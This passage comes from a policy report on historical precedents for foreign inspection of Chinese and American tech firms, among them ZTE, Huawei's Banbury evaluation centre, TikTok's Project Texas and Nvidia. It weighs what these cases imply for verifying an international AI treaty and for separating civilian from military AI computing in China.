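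American officials visited the subsidiary in Wuxi later that year, and the bureau removed it from the list on 7 October 2022. It removed the Shanghai subsidiary in December.

Also on 7 October, the bureau set fixed deadlines. If a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, the bureau starts to put the company on the Unverified List. After another 60 days, it can move the company to the Entity List. A company can therefore lose access to most American goods 120 days after the first request because its own government did not allow the check.

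The checks then resumed on a larger scale. The bureau removed 25 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List in December 2022 and another 27 in August 2023, shortly before the US commerce secretary visited Beijing. China's commerce ministry welcomed both decisions. The February listing explains the start of this cooperation better than easier travel or the new deadlines do, though Beijing may also have wanted calmer trade relations. China kept its strict pandemic rules until December 2022, after the cooperation had started. The bureau announced the deadlines on the day it cleared the Wuxi subsidiary, so they do not explain the first visit there.

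State ownership could have affected which companies were inspected, but the evidence is unclear. Yangtze Memory, a chipmaker with large state investors, was added to the Unverified List in October 2022 and moved to the Entity List that December. The US Bureau of Industry and Security justified the move by the risk that the company would pass goods to Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision, not by a blocked visit, so the case does not clearly show that Beijing protected a state-backed firm from inspectors.

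### The American overseers at ZTE

ZTE, a telecoms equipment maker in Shenzhen, accepted the most intrusive foreign oversight of any large Chinese technology company. In 2017 it admitted sending American equipment to Iran in breach of sanctions, agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion, and promised to discipline the employees responsible. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining them and had paid most of them their full bonuses, so it banned American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years.

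ZTE's phones used American chips and software, and its network equipment needed American parts. On 9 May, about three weeks after the ban, the company announced that it had stopped its main operations. President Trump then wrote that he was working with President Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business. The Chinese government was asking the Americans to offer the company a settlement rather than resisting a foreign investigation.

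Under the June 2018 agreement, ZTE paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the rules again. It replaced its whole board and senior management. For ten years, it also had to pay for a compliance team selected by the Commerce Department. The team was to monitor ZTE's compliance with American export law in real time, which required access to staff and records. It reported to the department as well as to ZTE's chief executive and board. A federal court in Texas had separately appointed its own monitor in 2017, who stayed until 2022.

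The arrangement resembled whole-lab inspection in that outsiders chosen by a foreign government had a continuing right to examine a Chinese company, which could not dismiss them. But the team looked only at compliance with export law. Its members had to know what ZTE bought, where the parts went and who the customers were, and they had no general mandate to study the company's research. ZTE could also treat the cost as part of a punishment for a proven offence, whereas AI inspectors would visit companies that had done nothing wrong.

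In 2018, ZTE's largest shareholder was a holding company that owned about 30 percent of it. State-owned aerospace companies, part of the industry that builds China's rockets and missiles, owned about half of the holding company. This gave them an indirect stake of about 15 percent in ZTE and a strong position in the holding company. ZTE's acceptance of foreign overseers therefore suggests that neither state ownership nor a military connection is enough to make a Chinese firm refuse them.

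The United States cut off Huawei a year after ZTE, but Huawei reached no similar settlement and spent heavily on replacements for American parts. A company that had already survived such a ban would have much less reason to accept ZTE's terms. The ZTE settlement may therefore be hard to repeat, partly because Chinese companies concluded that they should depend less on American suppliers.

### American drug inspectors in China

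American drug inspections are more routine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects foreign factories that make medicines for American patients. It opened offices in China in 2008, after contaminated heparin, a blood thinner made with Chinese ingredients, was linked to dozens of deaths in the United States. In 2025 the agency said it conducts about 3,000 foreign inspections a year, in more than 90 countries and across all the products it regulates, compared with 12,000 in the United States.

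Before the pandemic, the FDA inspected more than a hundred Chinese drug plants a year. Inspections fell to a small fraction of that number in 2020 and 2021, when inspectors could hardly travel, and have since partly recovered. China can also restrict the visits by withholding visas, as it did for some additional inspectors until Vice President Joe Biden raised the matter in Beijing in December 2013. So even these visits depend on the state, although the government does not approve each one as it does each end-use check.

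FDA inspectors examine production lines, laboratories, batch records and the computer logs of test equipment, and they copy documents. Their inspections are closer to a records audit than anything the end-use officers do. The agency has often given foreign plants up to 12 weeks' notice, mostly to arrange visas and travel, while it usually inspects American plants without warning. In May 2025 it announced that it would make more surprise inspections abroad.

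Under a 2012 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can treat a plant's drugs as adulterated and stop them at the border, without a court hearing, if the plant delays, limits or refuses an inspection. It can do the same if an inspection finds violations. In 2018 the FDA inspected a plant owned by Zhejiang Huahai, a private company whose blood pressure medicine contained a probable carcinogen, and then barred the plant's drugs for about three years.

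Some Chinese plants have nevertheless refused inspection. The FDA's public list of foreign factories that have turned its inspectors away includes a number of Chinese ones. Its warning letters also describe staff, in China and elsewhere, who hid records or kept inspectors out of a room. In the Chinese cases, Beijing had let the inspectors into the country but had not ordered the companies to cooperate.

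These refusals are consistent with the simple model of acceptance, because the drug plants did not defy an order from Beijing. The state had left them a commercial choice, and some chose to lose American sales rather than risk what inspectors would find. An AI treaty that allowed inspectors into China, without a domestic law compelling companies to cooperate, could lead to the same mixture of access and evasion.

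### Leverage, ownership and state consent

The last row of the table covers a visit that companies could refuse without penalty. In July 2026, a delegation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, travelled to Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou. Leading Chinese technology companies declined to meet it, according to *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026).

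| Request | What a refusal would cost the firm | Owner | Beijing's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit papers of Alibaba and similar firms | Its American listing | Mostly private | Refused, then agreed in 2022 | Access |
| Audit papers of PetroChina and similar firms | A listing that it hardly used | State | Agreed in 2022 | Firms left New York |
| End-use check at WuXi Biologics | Easy supply of American goods | Private | Delayed, then agreed | Access |
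| Compliance team at ZTE | All American parts | Partly state | Asked for a settlement | Access for ten years |
| FDA visits to drug plants | American sales | Mostly private | Usually allows entry | Access, with some refusals |
| Meetings with the commission | Nothing | Mixed | Unclear | No meetings |

In 2025 the commission had recommended tighter controls on technology exports to China, so the companies had good reason to avoid it. *The Uninvited Inspectors*, a commentary on a state newspaper's website, mocked the visitors (王, 2026). Razdan cited observers who saw the refusal as a new Chinese approach to technology diplomacy, which suggests that Beijing had some part in it, but the companies may equally have decided on their own. They refused even a conversation, which would have exposed far less than an audit, when refusing carried no penalty.

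What a company stood to lose is a better predictor of whether it accepted foreign inspection than who owned it. ZTE, which is backed by state aerospace companies, accepted more inspection than Alibaba did. PetroChina could leave the New York Stock Exchange because it had little at stake there. State ownership does seem to matter indirectly, since state-owned companies tend to rely on Chinese customers and capital, which leaves foreign regulators less to threaten them with. China Telecom would therefore be very hard for a foreign regulator to pressure.

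The audits and end-use checks needed Beijing's consent, even when the companies wanted them. No Chinese company in these cases let in American inspectors against its government's known wishes. Consent came late, usually after the United States had attached penalties to refusal. The sample is biased, however, because disputes become public when one side makes a threat. Quiet cooperation attracts little attention, and a request that Beijing ignored and Washington dropped would leave almost no public record.

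In all the successful cases, the Americans also controlled a stock exchange, component or customer that the Chinese company wanted. An AI treaty might offer companies nothing similar, because its main benefit, restraint by the rival country, would go to the state. Alibaba would bear the burden of opening its data centres and might gain nothing it could sell. In the earlier model, the firm's gain would shrink to whatever its government chose to give it, so its willingness to accept inspection would depend much more on Beijing.

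Negotiators could restore some of the firm's gain by tying chip sales to inspection, much as Russia tied its centrifuges to safeguards. But the offer loses value as Chinese chips improve, and threats may work less well than they did in 2018 or 2022. In 2025 Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need, and Washington suspended a major new export rule as part of the truce that followed.

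American companies respond to the same incentives. Chinese regulators inspect American drug factories that supply China, and in 2020 they suspended imports of the cancer drug Abraxane after finding problems at a plant in the United States. The drug's American owner had accepted the inspection because it wanted to sell in China. The Chinese government has no such leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic, so any pressure on them to admit Chinese inspectors would have to come from the US government.

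## Source-code inspection of Huawei, TikTok and American firms in China

Source code, the instructions that programmers write, reveals how a technology company's products work. Inspectors would have to read it in a thorough records audit of an AI company and in any whole-lab inspection. The best precedents are cases in which a company showed or offered to show its code to a government that distrusted it. Huawei did this in Britain for more than a decade, Microsoft and IBM did it in China, and TikTok offered to do it in the United States.

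### Huawei's centre in Banbury

Huawei became an important supplier to British telecoms networks after it won work on BT's network upgrade in 2004. British officials worried that the Chinese government might use the equipment to spy on those networks or shut them down. Under an arrangement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Its engineers searched Huawei's products for weaknesses and reported them to the government, the network operators and Huawei.

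Huawei owned and fully funded the centre, but the staff had to be British nationals with the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sponsored the clearances. The managing director in the early years had worked at GCHQ for 40 years, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015*. The centre had 25 staff in 2014 and 39 by the end of 2020.

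In 2013, a parliamentary committee thought the inspectors were too dependent on Huawei because the company employed them, and recommended that GCHQ employ them instead. Kim Darroch, then the National Security Adviser, disagreed in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). He argued that the staff could see Huawei's code and talk to its designers because they were employees, while the non-disclosure agreements Huawei had signed with hundreds of suppliers would have hindered outsiders. He proposed an oversight board instead, chaired by a GCHQ official with a Huawei executive as deputy. Treaty inspectors could hardly join the staff of Alibaba or OpenAI, so an AI treaty would need domestic laws that override such agreements.

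Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year and found only small problems. In the first audit, for example, it learned that Huawei's British managers had set the inspectors' bonuses without consulting the centre's management.

Huawei also opened some of its systems in China. When the HCSEC Oversight Board met at Huawei's Shanghai offices in June 2018, officials from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, asked how the company kept track of third-party software. They picked OpenSSL, a common encryption library, and had Huawei's live development database searched for it. The search found an unmanageable number of versions, some with known security holes, according to the board's *Annual Report 2019*. Huawei had thus let a foreign intelligence agency choose what to look up in its internal systems in China, and there is no public record of Beijing objecting.

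### Matching source code to running software

Telecoms equipment runs binaries, which are files of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code. The engineers in Banbury read source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had compiled in China. If Huawei had compiled different code from what it showed the inspectors, they would have learned nothing about the networks.

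The remedy was for HCSEC to compile the source code itself and compare the result with the binary that Huawei had shipped. The two files could differ in harmless details, such as the time of compilation, but the inspectors had to be able to explain every difference.

This works only if the same source code produces nearly the same binary each time. Suppose a product contains 10,000 files, and 200 of them come out differently each time it is compiled because some of the tools behave unpredictably. If the shipped version also differs in 200 files, any of them could contain a hidden change, and the inspectors would have to take all 200 apart.

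Huawei had trouble even before that stage because its headquarters had been sending Banbury only a subset of the source code. The company then redelivered the code for every product three months before the December 2017 deadline, and all the new packages contained more code than the old ones, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*. The board did not accuse Huawei of leaving code out on purpose.

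The inspectors had the full source code but still could not reproduce the binaries. Huawei and HCSEC chose four products for a trial, and by early 2018 they could compile one of them repeatably. No British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software that the networks did not have. The HCSEC Oversight Board blamed the failures on disorder at Huawei, where build machines contained leftovers from earlier jobs, many tools were long out of date, and some gave different output from the same input. HCSEC had described many of these faults in 2016, but Huawei rejected its findings at the time.

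By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds. Huawei promised to make such matching possible for all network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. But the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* described the matching as a bespoke project that Huawei's ordinary process could not yet repeat. The inspectors also had to examine five versions of the same 5G base station because Huawei had supplied different software to Britain's four operators.

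A successful match establishes only that the inspectors read the right code. They still have to find out whether the code is safe.

Inspectors of an AI company would have a similar problem. They might read a set of training code without knowing whether the company had used it to train its model. Re-running part of a declared training job, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, is the closest equivalent to compiling the code in Banbury. But the results of a re-run can also vary slightly, because thousands of chips may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. An inspectorate would need to allow for this variation without letting a company pass off a different job as the declared one.

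### The oversight board's verdicts

| Report | Main conclusion |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Huawei's risks to national security sufficiently mitigated |
| 2016 | The same |
| 2017 | The same |
| 2018 | Only limited assurance, because of unrepeatable builds and ageing components |
| 2019 | Limited assurance and no material progress |
| 2020 | Limited assurance and limited progress, with eight builds matched |
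| 2021 | Good progress on particular faults, but no overall improvement in quality |

The HCSEC Oversight Board (2016) concluded that the risks were sufficiently mitigated, and it repeated this conclusion in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), although Huawei's headquarters had not yet finished supplying the missing code. These early conclusions were probably too generous, and the board became less confident as the inspectors saw more.

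Much of what the inspectors found was poor workmanship. The software for one 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL in four different versions. A later release cut this to six copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. Huawei's own rules required programmers to use safe functions for copying data, but the inspectors found places where someone had redefined a safe function to run the unsafe one. In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators.

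Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better software engineering. The HCSEC Oversight Board called this no more than an initial budget for unspecified activities. A year later the inspectors found serious vulnerabilities in a product that had already been through the improvement programme.

The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Huawei (2019) went further and presented the 2019 report as confirmation that its equipment had no backdoors (hidden ways in). The evidence does not support that, because inspectors could not match the code to the software in British networks and so could not rule out a backdoor in that software. A deliberate flaw can also look exactly like an ordinary programming error.

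The centre nevertheless made British networks safer. In 2020 Huawei fixed every vulnerability that the inspectors reported. By the end of that year, Huawei and the operators had also updated or replaced 52 percent of the circuit boards that depended on an obsolete operating system. Another 23 percent had reached the end of their supported life, and 25 percent remained to be dealt with.

Huawei called for all suppliers to face an equally strict review, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*. The complaint was fair, because Britain had no similar centre for Ericsson or Nokia, so it is hard to tell how much worse Huawei's code was than theirs.

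### The centre after the 2020 ban

In July 2020 the British government told operators to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year, and to remove it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Two months earlier, the United States had restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology, so Huawei would have to redesign its products around other parts. The NCSC feared that it and HCSEC could not provide enough assurance about some of the new products, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*. That concern, rather than the discovery of a backdoor, was the technical reason for the decision. It was probably not the only reason, since the US government and many Conservative members of parliament had also been pressing for a ban.

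The American sanctions also made it hard for HCSEC to buy testing tools, because it was part of Huawei's British company, which was on the US trade blacklist. On 1 November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list. The HCSEC Oversight Board also complained that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

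City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that no annual report had appeared since 2021. It cited a *Telegraph* story that Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary, had decided to shelve publication. Inspections in Banbury were continuing, but without the reports the public had lost its main source of information about them while Huawei equipment was still in British networks.

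### TikTok's Project Texas

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, offered the American government more control than Huawei had given the British. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign takeovers, had begun asking about TikTok in 2019. In August 2020 it concluded that ByteDance could not do enough to address the security concerns, and President Trump ordered the company to sell TikTok's American business.

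An early compromise gave the American software company Oracle the job of checking TikTok's source code, and every later update, for backdoors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2020). That deal fell through, but TikTok developed the idea into a larger plan called Project Texas.

In July 2022 TikTok set up a separate American subsidiary for the work most likely to worry officials, such as handling user data and deciding which videos to remove. According to Lawfare, TikTok would nominate the subsidiary's directors, CFIUS would review them, and they would report to CFIUS, not ByteDance. American user data would stay on Oracle's servers, and Oracle would monitor data going in and out.

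Under the plan, ByteDance engineers, some of them in China, would continue to write the code. According to the appeals court opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024), the subsidiary and Oracle would review their changes, and TikTok said Oracle had full access to the source code. Oracle would also compile the approved code and deliver the finished app to the app stores. This was better than the arrangement in Banbury because nobody would have to prove afterwards that the app came from the code Oracle had read.

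TikTok sent CFIUS a 90-page draft security agreement in August 2022. The government would have had the power to:

- inspect TikTok's premises and materials;
- order audits at TikTok's expense;
- block changes to the app's terms of service in the United States;
- suspend the app if TikTok broke the agreement, a power that Dayton Daily News described as a "kill switch".

Gizmodo's account of the powers over audits and terms of service came from a leaked draft. Ama Adams, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray (2023), considered the inspection rights and the outside monitor fairly typical of CFIUS agreements, but she had never seen such explicit language requiring a structure with allegiance to the United States. TikTok pushed back on some points, seeking formal limits on the government's power and protection against sudden changes to the agreement, according to Tubefilter's *A leaked draft of TikTok’s U.S.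 government agreement shows unprecedented federal oversight* (2023).

TikTok said it had spent more than $2 billion on Project Texas. It also said CFIUS stopped substantive negotiations once it had the August 2022 draft.

### Why American officials rejected the plan

The Justice Department later told the courts that TikTok's source code had about 2 billion lines, and that Oracle had estimated it would need three years to review them. That is roughly 1.8 million lines a day, and ByteDance would have been changing the code in the meantime. A reviewer could concentrate on the riskiest parts, as HCSEC did with Huawei's products, but something could still be hidden elsewhere.

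Officials also objected to the arrangement itself, because some American data would still have reached China and ByteDance's executives would have kept some influence over the American business. The government believed it could not reliably detect violations and would have had to trust ByteDance to report them. ByteDance had damaged that trust in December 2022, when it admitted that employees, some of them in China, had looked up the data of American journalists while trying to find the source of leaks.

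TikTok replied that its proposal went well beyond other security agreements, and that the government's power to suspend the app would have given ByteDance a strong reason to comply. This argument is reasonable for violations the government could detect, but it does not address the worry about undetectable ones.

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok from January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the law on 6 December 2024 and accepted the officials' judgement that the draft agreement was inadequate. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, relying on the risk that China could collect data about some 170 million American users. The government had acknowledged having no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw. Its case rested on what Beijing could order ByteDance to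 do in future, which a review of current code can't determine.

### Beijing's hold on the algorithm

TikTok's most valuable technology is its recommendation engine, the software that chooses the next video for each user. In August 2020, weeks after Trump ordered the sale, China added technology for personalised recommendations to its catalogue of restricted exports. ByteDance then needed a Chinese licence to sell the engine to an American buyer. In March 2023, on the day that TikTok's chief executive testified to Congress, China's commerce ministry said that a sale would involve exporting technology and need government approval. In October 2026, China proposed extending the same catalogue to large AI models.

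Beijing does not appear to have stopped ByteDance from showing TikTok's source code to Oracle. In practice, it distinguished between letting a foreign company read the recommendation algorithm and letting one own it. This is fairly encouraging, because an AI inspectorate would want only to read the code. But Oracle was ByteDance's own contractor, and Beijing might treat foreign government officials differently.

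The licence gave Beijing a veto over the sale. In April 2025 the parties were close to a deal when Trump announced new tariffs on China, and ByteDance reportedly told the White House that Beijing would no longer approve the sale. US and Chinese officials agreed on a framework in Madrid that September. A senior official at China's internet regulator said the framework included licensing the algorithm to the American business.

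### The 2026 joint venture

The deal closed on 22 January 2026. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent of the new American company, just under the law's 20 percent limit for owners from a hostile country. According to Fortune (2025), Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX hold 15 percent each, and affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold 30.1 percent. Other new investors hold the remaining 5 percent. Americans make up most of the seven-member board.

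The joint venture licenses the recommendation engine from ByteDance and retrains it on American users' data, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). Because the engine learns from data what to promote, a reviewer could read all its source code without discovering a bias it had learned. The joint venture is also responsible for checking software and moderating content, according to a memo described in Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Oracle stores the data and audits compliance with the security terms. Outside experts are to audit and certify the data protection programme, according to Chain Store Age.

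Oracle now audits a company that it partly owns and that pays it for cloud services. Huawei also paid for its inspectors in Banbury, but a GCHQ official chaired the board that oversaw them and the NCSC approved their work programme. The TikTok arrangement seems to have less independent oversight. Critics in Congress have questioned whether the licence is legal, since the 2024 law forbids cooperation with ByteDance on running the recommendation algorithm. Trump had declared in September 2025 that the deal met the law's requirements.

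The technical safeguards are much like those of Project Texas, which the previous administration rejected. The main difference is that Americans control the board, which may be a sensible reason to accept similar safeguards because it reduces Beijing's power to give the company orders. Trump also wanted to keep the app running and had promised voters that he would save it (Sherman, 2026).

Both governments had to agree to the TikTok deal. Search Engine Journal's *TikTok US Deal Closes After Years Of Regulatory Uncertainty* cited a White House official who said the United States and China had finalised the deal together. But Chain Store Age reported that Beijing had never publicly acknowledged supporting it.

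### American firms under Chinese inspection

China has had similar fears about American technology, especially since Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how widely the US National Security Agency spied on foreign networks.

Microsoft was the first large American company to respond by showing its code. In 2003 China joined a Microsoft programme that lets governments read the source code of Windows. Microsoft dealt with the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Centre, which Western researchers have linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In 2016 Microsoft opened a "transparency centre" in Beijing, where officials could examine code but not take it away. It already had similar centres in the United States and Europe.

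Access to the source code did not make the Chinese government trust Windows. In 2014, after 11 years of access, it barred central government offices from buying Windows 8. Microsoft then formed a joint venture with a state-owned defence electronics group and produced a special edition of Windows 10 that let Chinese agencies use their own encryption. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Beijing had ordered state offices to replace foreign computers and software within three years. China had reasons to drop Windows that inspection could not remove, because it wanted its own software industry and feared American sanctions.

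IBM opened its code under more direct pressure. In late 2014 Chinese regulators issued rules that would have required banks' technology suppliers to file their source code with the government. American business groups and officials objected, and Beijing suspended the rules in April 2015. That October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that IBM had begun to let officials from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology read the code of some products in a controlled room, but not remove any of it. IBM said it gave governments neither access to client data nor a backdoor into its technology. The ministry published no findings, so it is unclear whether the visits reassured anyone.

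Nvidia's case is the closest to AI inspection. In July 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed for China to comply with American export rules. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 and submit documents. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for advanced chips to include location tracking.

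Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and its chief security officer published an article arguing that secret off switches would help hackers. Within weeks, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told Alibaba, ByteDance and others to stop ordering another Nvidia chip. The regulator published no technical evidence. It may have been worried about security, but whether or not the accusation was true, it also served Beijing's aim of getting Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

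### Willingness and proof

| Company | What it showed or offered | What its home government did | What the other government decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Source code, engineers and searches of its systems | No known objection from Beijing | Barred new 5G equipment in 2020 |
| TikTok | Source code, outside audits and a power to suspend the app | Beijing tolerated code review but restricted a sale | Rejected the offer and required a sale |
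| Microsoft | Source code to read on site | Washington let it go ahead | Used Windows, then moved to replace it |
| IBM | Source code of some products to read on site | Washington opposed compulsory disclosure but did not stop IBM | Announced no verdict |
| Nvidia | A denial and explanations | Washington controls the export of advanced chip technology | Discouraged purchases |

None of these companies refused to cooperate, and all had a large market to protect. The Chinese companies were at least as open as the American ones. Huawei and TikTok gave outsiders a continuing role, while Microsoft and IBM only let officials read code in a room. Huawei and TikTok were in more danger of losing their customers, so pressure may explain the difference better than nationality does.

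Home governments mostly did not interfere when inspectors only read code. Nvidia might have met more resistance if it had tried to prove its case to Chinese officials. A convincing answer would have involved detailed chip designs, and Nvidia would probably have needed an American export licence to share them. Washington would then have decided how much Nvidia could show, much as Beijing decided whether auditors could release their papers.

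In each case the inspecting government could remain unsatisfied however much the company cooperated. The British inspectors could not verify most of the code they read because Huawei's engineering was poor. The Americans doubted that anyone could keep up with TikTok's code, and feared what Beijing might order later. China's industrial policy favoured other suppliers. A company can improve its engineering, but it can do very little about the other problems. Lasting distrust after an inspection is therefore weak evidence that the company obstructed it.

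The inspectors were also hard for companies to trust, because GCHQ and the Ministry of State Security both break into foreign computer systems. An agency that learns of a flaw in widely used software can exploit it instead of reporting it. In 2019 HCSEC found a flaw so serious that British officials delayed giving Huawei the full details, so that British operators could protect their networks first. The delay was sensible, but a company in Huawei's position could not be sure that nobody was exploiting the flaw in the meantime. An international inspectorate with no intelligence role would be easier to accept, provided that member states did not place spies on its staff.

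These cases probably make AI inspection look harder than it would be at the milder levels. The British and American governments wanted to know whether complicated software could ever harm them. An inspector who counts chips or adds up chip-hours has a narrower question to answer, and does not need to trust the company's future intentions if the visits continue. Whole-lab inspection is much closer to the inspection of Huawei, because inspectors would have to read a large, constantly changing body of code and confirm that the company was running only that code.

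The dispute over Nvidia suggests a further difficulty for verification that relies on special hardware. The Cyberspace Administration sees an American chip that reports its location or its work to outsiders as a security risk. Chinese and American engineers could design such a device together, publish the design and take apart chips that each side had picked at random. They would then have to establish that the chips still running in the data centre matched the ones they had taken apart.

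## Whether civilian AI computing can be separated from military and state computing

Governments would find an AI treaty easier to accept if inspectors visited only civilian data centres. Neither China nor the United States would let foreign inspectors read a submarine designer's job logs, but both might allow visits to a data centre that trains chatbots and hosts online shops. If even one of the data centre's customers is a weapons laboratory, however, the host government has good reason to keep inspectors out, as bargaining theory predicts. The chance that governments accept inspections therefore depends partly on how much each country mixes military and civilian work in the same data centres.

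### Military-civil fusion as policy and practice

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged China's arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Military-civil fusion, which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi Jinping made central to defence policy, also opens military contracts to civilian companies and universities. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) notes that Beijing has used the term less in public lately, though its goals have not changed. The Pentagon describes the policy as a way to obtain technology from organisations that "appear to be civilian entities", according to Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies* (2026).

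In practice, the policy relies a good deal on money. Military suppliers can get subsidies, a better reputation and access to later contracts that the armed forces do not advertise. The Chinese state can also use compulsion, since the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets it requisition civilian property in an emergency. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 is milder, but it lets the President put military orders ahead of a company's other orders.

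China's national supercomputing centres are an older example of civilian and military work sharing the same computers. The military's National University of Defense Technology built the Tianhe supercomputers at the centres in Tianjin and Guangzhou, which sell computing time to civilian scientists and manufacturers. In 2015 the US government put both centres on its trade blacklist because it believed the machines were also used in work on nuclear explosives. If that was right, an inspector reading the job queue would have found weapons research alongside civilian work.

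### Who sells AI to the Chinese military

McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published between January 2023 and December 2024. The contracts covered many areas, including language models, drones, simulators and logistics systems. Of the 1,560 organisations that won at least one contract, the researchers studied the 338 that won two or more. The table gives their results. The count for state-owned companies is inferred from the published averages.

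| Supplier | Contracts | Share of contracts | Published value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | about 410 | 26 percent | $242.9 million | 63 percent |
| Universities and research institutes | 423 | 26 percent | $43.4 million | 11 percent |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 764 | 48 percent | $100.8 million | 26 percent |

State defence groups won most of the money, though private suppliers won the most contracts. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90 contracts. The only private supplier with 20 or more was iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech-recognition company iFlytek. Civilian universities also took part. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 contracts in two years, including work on tracking fast-moving targets, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance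 Military AI*. CSET's earlier *Harnessed Lightning* also found that most suppliers of AI equipment to the military were private technology companies founded after 2010.

The sample has serious gaps. It leaves out classified contracts, which probably include the most sensitive work, and some notices from early 2023. More than a quarter of the notices give no price. Companies reported their own ownership, and many of the "private" ones almost certainly have informal ties to the state. The contracts with published prices totaled $535.5 million, a tiny part of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year.

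The notices identify who sold a product but not where the computing took place. A company can deliver drone software to a naval base without ever running a military job in its own data centre. The study is therefore good evidence that China's civilian AI industry supplies the armed forces, but much weaker evidence that an inspector at a commercial data centre would come across military secrets.

### Military use of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei products

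*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of military procurement documents over six months that requested tools built on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to 100 Trust, a company in Shanxi province whose servers run mainly on Huawei's Kunpeng and Ascend chips. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that used DeepSeek, according to OODA Loop's *How China could use DeepSeek for an era of war*.

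A Reuters investigation found fewer cases, about a dozen tenders in 2025 that named DeepSeek (Taiwan News, 2025). Reuters also found demand for Huawei chips among military-linked organisations, but it could not verify every tender that Cheung and Lau had seen. It could not establish whether all the products existed, since a patent or tender may not lead to a product (TechCentral). Cheung and Lau cite complaints from some Chinese military researchers that DeepSeek's largest models do not fit on small drones and that a smaller one sometimes chose targets too aggressively.

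Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so none of this required the company's cooperation. Chinese military researchers had earlier adapted Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, without permission. A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly helping the Chinese military, but the US government has not published evidence for this. DeepSeek did not answer questions about military use, and Huawei declined to comment on the use of its chips, according to Taipei Times (2025).

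The military has also asked suppliers to deploy Alibaba's models, according to ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which draws on CSET's research. These models are also mostly open. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military with operations against American targets. The newspaper could not verify the claim, and Alibaba called it nonsense.

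The evidence of a military link is weaker still for Baidu. In January 2024 its shares fell more than 10% after a newspaper reported that a military university had tested a system on Baidu's Ernie chatbot. Baidu replied that it had no relationship with the researchers, who had apparently used the public version.

Running a model on a drone or on a server at a military base leaves no trace in its developer's data centre. If most military use takes this form, DeepSeek could admit inspectors to its training clusters without exposing military users. But if a model were fine-tuned for the navy on Alibaba's own cloud, inspectors there could discover that work. Public documents rarely show whether such fine-tuning happens.

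### The Pentagon's list

The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies is the best-known official attempt to identify the firms that help China's armed forces. Alibaba and Baidu joined it in June 2026, in an update that made the list 54 companies longer than the 2025 version, according to Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List* (2026). The Pentagon had announced a nearly identical version on 13 February and then withdrawn it (DLA Piper, 2026). Huawei and Tencent are also on the list (Jamison, *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List*, 2026).

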